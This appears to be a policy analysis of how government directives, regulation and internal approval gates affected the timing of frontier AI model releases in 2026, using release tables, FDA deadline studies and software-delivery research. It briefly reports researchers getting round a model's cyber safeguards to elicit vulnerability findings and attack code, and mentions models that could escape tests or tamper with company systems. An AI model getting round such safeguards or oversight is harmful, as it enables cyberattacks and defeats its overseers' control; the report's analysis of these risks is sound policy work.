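The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method and reported that it blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published these tests.

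On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after disabling it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

Anthropic argued that the directive was disproportionate. In its tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, so removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic added that no advanced model resists every jailbreak, and that companies could hardly release frontier models if every narrow jailbreak led to a withdrawal.

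The first argument is sound for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It is weaker against the worry that someone could develop the method further and reach abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, since both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic said the method had not exposed any of these abilities, but an official with a few days' notice could not have been sure. The government hasn't publicly explained its reasoning, and it was in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, which also makes the case harder to judge from outside.

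| | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Status when the government acted | Not yet released | In general release for three days |
| Form of the intervention | Request | Export control directive |
| Who went without the model | Everyone except the chosen partners | All customers |
| Length | 13 days | 19 days |
| What came before general access | More CAISI tests and meetings | A new classifier, CAISI tests and the end of the controls |

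### Review before release and withdrawal after it

Fable 5's withdrawal added nothing to its decision delay or rollout delay, because both had ended on 9 June. Measuring government influence by launch dates would therefore miss the withdrawal. Yet losing a model for 19 days can do more damage than waiting 13 days for a new one, since customers may have built products on the existing model. Developers can also plan for a review before release, start it early and run it alongside other work, which they can't do with an order that arrives on a Friday evening.

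Withdrawal lets officials wait for evidence from real use. Outside researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, which another two weeks of testing might have missed. But withdrawal can't undo harm or recall published weights.

The possibility of withdrawal may also lengthen reviews before release. OpenAI began its restricted preview two weeks after Anthropic received the directive, and called the preview the strongest path to broader availability. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it promised more extensive testing before future releases. If Anthropic does this, the directive could delay later models, even though it didn't delay Fable 5's launch.

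### Europe's 20 business days

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law treats as posing *systemic risk*. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's duties.

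Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must assess a model's systemic risks and judge them acceptable before placing it on the European market. It must also write a Model Report that describes the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The Commission's AI Office receives the report by the time of release but doesn't have to approve it. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version first.

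The code gives at least 20 business days as guidance on how much time evaluation teams need for most risks and methods. A developer whose teams start testing on snapshots does not have to leave 20 business days between finishing a model and releasing it. A short window for one outside evaluator also doesn't prove a breach. For example, UK AISI's three working days with Opus 4.6 could be compatible with the code if other teams had been testing for a month.

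The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip it for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. As an example of a proper search, the code describes a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days, which is separate from the time needed for testing.

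European officials therefore have no general veto before release. Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026. Legally, such an order is closer to what happened to Fable 5 than to what happened to GPT-5.6, though the Commission must follow a set procedure.

### State laws

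California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a transparency report before or at the same time as they release a new frontier model. Because the transparency report can appear on the day of release, the law adds work without imposing a waiting period. These developers must also normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

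New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same approach. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, whose company Anthropic supported all three laws, describes them as transparency legislation that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. None of the three imposes a fixed wait between a test and a release. A developer that had never written such documents might need extra weeks the first time, but OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards before the laws existed.

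California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI models and the other on a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he published recommendations that include mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). How much these proposals would delay releases depends on details such as whether the tester must finish before the developer can launch. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect how California carries out SB 53 to influence AI rules well beyond the state.

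### Proposals for a federal clock

The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would make federal review compulsory. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

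That last rule protects developers from an indefinite wait. It also means that if an agency had too few reviewers, some models would be released unreviewed instead of late, and the agency would have to choose which ones.

Amodei has proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse releases, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. He wants the government's power limited to prevent political favouritism, but his essay sets no deadline for a decision. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has also called for mandatory testing by CAISI, and suggested that such rules would favour large, well-funded companies.

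The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September sets deadlines that apply whether or not a company is about to release a model. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What deadlines did to drug approvals

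No country has reviewed AI models under a legal deadline for long enough to show the deadline's effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new medicines under deadlines for decades. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that finance more reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to act on most applications within a set time. By the 2000s this was usually ten months, or six for priority drugs. The FDA can meet the deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more information, and a drug does not become legal to sell just because the FDA is late.

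Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, first examined whether these deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using data on new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005. They found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines.

They then used odds ratios to compare drugs from 1993 onwards that were approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds in one group are twice those in the other.

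| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs had these problems. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of the drugs approved just before a deadline were too, but the interval runs from under 3 per cent to about 36 per cent. The study is decent evidence that the two groups differed, but it can't estimate the size of the difference well.

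Three FDA employees, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the study in a letter to the same journal. They argued that the data contained errors and that, after correction, the link between deadlines and safety problems was not statistically significant. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn replied that they had rerun the analysis with corrections and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. There were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result substantially, so the exact odds ratios deserve little weight.

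Later work supports the general pattern. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may happen because deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those approved close to the deadline had later safety events at about 1.9 times the rate of the others.

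Even so, the deadline may not have caused the problems. Reviewers take longer over drugs with worrying data, so those drugs are more likely to still be under review near the deadline. Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer safety events than the rest. Fast reviews were evidently not dangerous in themselves, probably because many of the fastest approvals were easy cases. Hard cases and hurried decisions could both have contributed, and nobody has tested this by assigning FDA deadlines at random.

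### How far the comparison goes

The bunching of decisions near deadlines is the finding most likely to apply to AI reviews. If Congress gave the NSA 30 days to review a model, with an option of 30 more, decisions would probably cluster around days 30 and 60, and the models that are hardest to assess would be among the last. A reviewer with an unanswered question on day 59 would have to either drop it or write a recommendation based on weak evidence. The pressure could be stronger than at the FDA, because under the bill the developer could release the model if the NSA missed the deadline.

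A deadline's effect depends on what it applies to. The 30 days in the executive order limit the government's access and don't require officials to decide anything, so the drug studies provide little evidence about their effect. The European figure of 20 business days encourages evaluators to take more time, which is the opposite of the FDA deadline's effect.

A drug's side effect may take years to appear in enough patients for anyone to notice, whereas outsiders found Fable 5's weakness within days and Anthropic had a new classifier in less than three weeks. A hurried approval is therefore less harmful for a model that runs on the developer's servers, at least when the fault is in the safeguards. A quick fix doesn't help if the weights are public or if a serious attack comes first.

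The FDA comparison can also exaggerate the delay a review causes. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, but clinical trials take up most of that time. The deadlines that Carpenter and colleagues studied cover only the months after a company submits its results.

Repeating the drug study for AI would require each model's review start date, deadline and decision date, along with a record of later incidents. Researchers would have only a few models a year to compare, and the US center that tests them has stopped publishing its findings.

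## Do approval stages reduce the number or pace of releases?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released flagship models at least as often in 2026 as in 2025, even though approval stages had multiplied. This would be expected if the companies had enough testing staff, because a steady approval delay postpones releases without making them less frequent. But the companies were also developing models faster, and might have released more without the approval stages.

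### Releases since January 2025

The table covers each company's most capable general models up to 18 November 2026. It leaves out models built mainly for coding and "Pro" versions, which mostly run the same model with more computing power. Most dates up to June 2026 come from the research organisation Epoch AI, and those for November 2026 come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). For Claude Opus 5, the table uses 24 July, the day the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores. 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

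| Developer | Model | Limited release | General release | Days since previous general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 24 February 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | – | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
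| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | None | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | As Mythos 5, same day | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | – | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1 September 2026 | 39 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
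| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | As Mythos 5.2, same day | 9 November 2026 | 48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | – | 27 February 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | o3 | – | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | – | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | – | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | – | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | – | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | – | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
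| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Due within days | At least 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 17 November 2026 | At most 75 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 17 June 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 18 November 2025 | 154 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | October 2026 | About eight months |
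| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | About a month or less |

Anthropic sped up the most. It made four general releases in 2025 and eight in 2026, and the median gap between releases fell from 87 days to about 44. This is partly because it added the Fable line alongside Opus. But Opus models alone came out a median of 60 days apart in 2026, still faster than in 2025.

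OpenAI released five flagship models in 2025 and five in 2026, with a median gap between releases of 73 days in 2025 and roughly 70 in 2026. If GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, counted as a flagship, the 2026 median would be under 60 days.

Google's pace is harder to measure because the company sells previews for months before the final version. Customers had used previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March 2025, so the gap before Gemini 3 Pro was nearly eight months counting from the first preview, or five counting from the final version. Google then went about eight months in 2026 without a new flagship on general release. This is the only long gap in the table that could suggest a slowdown.

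The clearest change is in the limited-release column, which is empty for 2025. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon each spent 13 days in limited release before wider release. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese weekly news summary, noted that Google had entered Carbon in the US government's voluntary pre-release tests but gave no reason for restricting access to selected cyber defenders. So approval stages may have changed who gets a model first without reducing the number of models released.

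Smaller and specialised models add many more releases. These are the main ones.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4 (22 May), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Haiku 4.5 (15 October) | Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Sonnet 5.5 (September), Haiku 5.5 (by early November) |
| OpenAI | o3-mini (31 January), GPT-4.1 (14 April), o4-mini (16 April), GPT-5 mini and nano (7 August), GPT-5-Codex (15 September), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 March), GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna (July), GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol (September), GPT-6.1 Terra (late October), GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November) |
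| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite (17 June), Gemini 3 Flash (17 December) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.8 Flash (2 September), 4 Hydrogen (12 November), 4 Neon (18 November), and 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash |

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 14 major models from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic and 11 from Google between 1 January and 18 November 2026, or an average of one every 23, 27 and 29 days respectively. Meta's seven brought the total to 44. Twelve of the 44 came out in the last six weeks, more than twice the rate of the preceding nine months. But a newspaper is likely to run such a count after a busy month, so the article's timing may partly explain the jump.

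Such counts also depend on what qualifies as a model. Amar Ujala's list for OpenAI omits GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model that only approved organisations can use. Releases vary in how much they improve on earlier models, so a developer could double its count by splitting each improvement in two. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, Opus 4.6 was 5.9 points above Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 was only 0.8 points above Opus 4.6.

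### How long each model stays in the lead

Epoch AI also tracks which released model has the highest score on the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
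| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The four longest leads began in 2023 and 2024. If approval stages had slowed the whole industry, leads might instead have grown longer as companies added stages. This is weak evidence about any particular developer, because a delay at one company can be hidden when a rival releases something better in the meantime.

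The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times, but it often passed from one OpenAI model to another. The dates show that o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. Some leads would have lasted longer if it had counted only statistically significant differences.

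A withheld model can't take the lead in these data. Epoch AI gives no score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering to selected partners when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0 against GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, which is effectively a tie. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, GPT-5.5 Pro might never have led. When one company withholds a model, it can therefore lengthen another company's lead, even if neither changes how often it releases models.

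### Releasing another model instead

A company that holds back its strongest model can still release others. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released the less capable GPT-6.1 Sol. It released the lightweight GPT-6.1 Terra in October. A count of releases would show no gap, even though customers never got the strongest version of 6.1.

It is unclear whether OpenAI released Sol to make up for Astra's absence. Companies usually sell models in several sizes, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol alongside GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. To show that Sol was a substitute, one would need evidence that OpenAI released it earlier than planned, improved it or promoted it more heavily because Astra was held back.

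For some work, the smaller model can be nearly as good. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). This is one benchmark under conditions OpenAI chose. If the result is representative of coding, programmers would lose little from a decision to release Sol and hold Astra. Customers with long, unsupervised tasks, for which OpenAI had planned GPT-6.1 Astra, might lose more.

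Anthropic's spring releases are the best example of why release counts mislead. While Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models, it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and the gaps between its general releases were getting shorter. Someone who studied only release frequency would conclude that Anthropic had sped up during one of the best-documented safety holds.

Anthropic kept its split between Fable and Mythos in November. TecAdmin reports that only verified organisations and some enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. The public gets the model on the same day but may not get all its abilities. Here the gate limits what customers can do with the release but doesn't delay it.

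Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May but had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro by October, according to United Daily News. It kept updating the Flash line until September, so its total number of releases does not show the long gap between flagships. Google may have shelved the Pro model for reasons other than a safety review, since companies also drop models that are too expensive to run or not good enough to sell.

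### What else changed

Even if releases had clearly become more or less frequent, this wouldn't show that approval stages were the cause. Companies often add approval stages because their models have become more capable, and more capable models bring in more money to train and test the next ones. The number of approval stages and the number of releases can therefore increase together without either causing the other.

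Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The pace increased roughly when companies began training reasoning models. Many of the same companies were adopting their first safety policies around that time.

The strongest evidence about development speed is METR's autumn 2026 finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

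Anthropic's releases, which can be compared with this range, had a median gap of 87 days in 2025. If releases kept exact pace with development, the gap should have shrunk in proportion.

| Assumed increase in development speed | Expected gap between releases | Actual median gap in 2026 | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 67 days | 44 days | Releases sped up more than development |
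| 2 times | 44 days | 44 days | Releases kept pace |
| 3 times | 29 days | 44 days | Anthropic released a third fewer models than expected |

All three readings are compatible with METR's estimate. If the last is right, gates could have prevented many releases, while the first would suggest they prevented none. The comparison also assumes that faster development produces more releases, but Anthropic could instead wait and make each release a bigger improvement.

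METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI used in research, though this figure is very uncertain. METR also warned that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which could overstate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

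Other evidence is weaker. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues at METR disagree. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at around 12 times in informal polls. METR gave those answers little weight because staff put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

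Part of METR's evidence came from unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Release data therefore leave out some of the models that matter most for measuring the effect of an approval stage.

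Competition also affects release dates. All three companies released new flagships within ten days in November 2026, and OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same per token as Fable 5.2, which had been released eight days earlier. A company may rush a model through approval because a rival has just launched one, or delay a finished model until a better week to release it.

Some approval stages also take months to affect releases. According to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, Anthropic's postponed training run will start in January at the earliest. It therefore can't affect releases before 2027. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule in the meantime, but no public schedule shows whether any were late.

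### What software teams report

There is better evidence on approval stages in ordinary software development, where teams may release changes every day. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed surveys from 2014 to 2017 with more than 23,000 responses. They asked how teams approved changes to live software and compared the answers with four measures of performance:

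- how long a change takes to reach users
- how often the team releases changes
- how long it takes to restore service after a failure
- what share of changes cause a failure

Teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to recover from failures. Their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work, or that had no approval process, performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear relationship with performance.

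The 2019 report from DORA, the research programme behind these surveys, found that organisations with heavy external approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It again found no sign that formal approval reduced failures. Teams that clearly understood how their changes got approved did better, which suggests that some of the problem is confusion about the process rather than the number of steps.

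These studies are good evidence that external approval often accompanies slow delivery, but only weak evidence that approval causes the slowness. The surveys compare organisations at one point in time, and approval processes weren't assigned at random. A company that has suffered bad failures may introduce approvals in response. Banks and hospitals may have both strict approvals and old software that is hard to change.

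Respondents also report their own performance, so someone frustrated by a change board might overestimate how long it takes, and a team that approves its own changes might miss some of its failures. People who answer surveys about modern software practices are probably more enthusiastic about them than the average engineer. Measurements taken automatically from teams' software would avoid some of these problems.

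The comparison with frontier AI is strongest for small updates, such as a better classifier or a bug fix. Requiring an executive's signature for every such update would probably delay it without making it much safer. The comparison is weaker for new flagship models, which come out a few times a year and may have abilities nobody on the team expected. A software team can usually reverse a bad change within hours, but a developer can't reverse a cyberattack already carried out with its model. The approvals in *Accelerate* also often involved managers who knew little about the change, rather than several weeks of tests by specialists.

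DORA has also studied AI-assisted programming. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability. In 2025, it found that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still lower stability. If the 2025 finding holds at AI companies, a developer could release more often and have more failures even without changing its approval process.

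### A better study

A better study would start with every *candidate model*, meaning any model the developer seriously considered releasing, even if it never did. For each, researchers would record when training ended, when a test first showed an important ability, when each gate opened and closed, when the safeguards were ready, and when the developer approved, limited, held or cancelled the release. They would also record the planned release date before the results came in, because the developer could otherwise revise its plan and claim that nothing was late.

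Models still awaiting release when the study ends should stay in the data. Statisticians call these *censored observations*, meaning that the researchers know how long the delay has lasted so far but not its final length. Epoch AI treats the latest lead in its data similarly, measuring it up to the most recent date and warning that it could continue.

Suppose a study follows six models and ends with two unreleased.

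| Model (invented example) | Days since first capability result | Status when the study ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Released |
| B | 35 | Still in testing |
| C | 40 | Released |
| D | 60 | Released |
| E | 90 | Released |
| F | 150 | On hold |

Without B and F, the average delay is 55 days, the median is 50 days and no delay exceeds 90 days. But even if the developer released B and F immediately after the study, the average over all six models would be 67.5 days, so the true average is at least that long.

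The *Kaplan–Meier method*, a standard way to analyse such data in medicine, counts each model for as long as researchers observed it. Developers release one of the six models on day 30, so five-sixths are still unreleased. Researchers last observe model B on day 35, which leaves four models under observation on day 40. Developers release one of these that day, so the share still unreleased is 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5 per cent. The same calculation gives about 42 per cent after day 60 and 21 per cent after day 90. The median delay is therefore 60 days instead of 50.

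The method assumes that the unfinished models are as likely to be released as the rest. That assumption may be wrong if the developer is holding them back because their tests went badly, and then even the corrected figure would be too low. Researchers should record a cancellation as a separate outcome, since treating GPT-6.1 Astra as late would imply that OpenAI will eventually release it. If a company has shelved a model but may return to it, they should keep the model in the data as unfinished.

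Anthropic had at least three candidates for such a study on 5 November 2026, when METR published its review. The Indian Express reported that training had finished on "Model 2" in July, "Model 3" in August or September and "Model 4" in September or October. By 5 November, Model 2 had gone between 97 and 127 days without a release after its training finished. Anthropic may have released one of these models soon afterwards as Fable 5.2, or may never have intended to sell any of them, so researchers would need its internal records to classify them.

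To estimate the gates' effect, researchers would also need a comparison. They could compare models just above a capability threshold with similar models just below it, or compare a company that introduced a gate early with rivals that had not yet done so. Other changes in 2026 could distort both comparisons, but less than they would distort a comparison of one year with the next.

The small sample would still be a problem. Anthropic's eight gaps in 2026 average about 44 days, plus or minus roughly 18 days if the gaps are treated as independent. An approval stage that added a week to each gap would be undetectable in data like these. Combining data from several companies would help if they recorded the same events in the same way.

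Companies are unlikely to publish their planned release dates while rivals could use them. They could give the dates to an embedded evaluator when training ends and allow publication a year later, when most of the models would be out of date.

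## Does holding back a release slow development?

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and for 105 days before the public could use a model of the same class. Holding back a public release restricts customers' access, but employees can still use the model to write code and analyse experiments. They can also run many copies of it as agents, and other teams can keep training its successor.

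Holding back a release could speed up development, because computing power that would have served customers can go to research. Suppose serving a new model would take 10,000 chips for 105 days, and each chip rents for $2 an hour (both numbers are invented). A hold would free chip time worth about $50 million. But a company that sells its model at a profit would have earned more than $50 million from those chips, and could have spent the money renting more chips for research. A hold therefore helps research mainly when chips are scarce, as they may have been at Anthropic in April. It also frees fewer chips if customers keep using an older model.

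A hold could also slow research in other ways. The company has less revenue to spend on chips and salaries. It also learns less about how the model fails, because its employees ask for different things than millions of customers do. Engineers who would have worked on the next model may have to build safeguards for this one. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its October share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

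### Mythos inside Anthropic

According to Mythos Preview's system card, staff could not use the model until it had passed a new alignment review, which took 24 hours. The model was never released to the public.

The hold appears to have done little to slow development. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while it held back Mythos-class models, and METR later estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled in a year. However, this evidence doesn't rule out that Anthropic would have moved even faster without the hold.

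The best evidence that the hold set Anthropic back is Amodei's statement that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The hold clearly reduced Anthropic's lead in products, but its researchers already had the model, so they lost much less, at least at first. Losing a few months of Mythos sales could have reduced the research budget later, but the company raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to an Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the lost revenue probably didn't limit its research.

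The evidence on user feedback is mixed. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared while staff were using it under monitoring, so employees can find some serious faults without customers. But Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite Anthropic's own testing. Both examples concern safety. Customer feedback may also help engineers make a model more capable, but there is little public evidence of how much of this help Anthropic lost by holding back a release.

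Anthropic had to build better cyber classifiers before June, but the people who build classifiers may not be the people who design new models. Without staffing records, nobody outside the company can tell how many engineers moved from research to safeguards during the Mythos hold, or whether this work delayed the next model.

### Gates on release, internal use and training

A developer that wants to slow development has to restrict something other than release. The table shows where Anthropic and OpenAI placed their gates in 2026.

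| What the gate restricts | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Internal use, training, sales to selected partners | Mythos-class models until June |
| Wide use by staff | Testing and limited use of the model, research with older models | A frontier model that Anthropic has not named |
| Use in capabilities research | Safety work with the new model, capabilities research with older ones | Anthropic's 14-day rule |
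| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining, research with finished models | OpenAI's two-week pause in August |
| Pretraining of the next model | Further training of existing models | Anthropic's move from November to January |

The right gate depends partly on the danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes between attackers who misuse a model and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. A release gate keeps most attackers away, but it doesn't stop a model from breaking out of a test or tampering with the company's systems. OpenAI wrote that this second danger applies to internal development as well as to release.

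Anthropic appears to have since held a model back from its own staff for much longer than a day. Amodei wrote in his November essay, as quoted by Johnson, that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model", limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened the controls. He called the delay costly but didn't give its length. Restricting internal use should slow development more than delaying release does, because researchers lose the use of the model too. How much more depends on who still had access, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

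### Anthropic's November measures

Amodei's first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), called for slower development: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The second essay, of 30 November 2026, describes two steps Anthropic has taken towards this and one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

Anthropic had planned to begin *pretraining* its next model in November but moved this to January, a delay of "at least six weeks" in Amodei's words. Taken together, the two months and the six-week minimum allow a delay of 42 to 91 days. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Amodei wrote that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

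Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft, Scripps News reported. So this delay took people away from other work, but it is harder to show that the Mythos hold did the same.

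The model that Anthropic postponed had not started pretraining, though some journalists, such as Johnson, described the six weeks as a delay to the release of a finished model.

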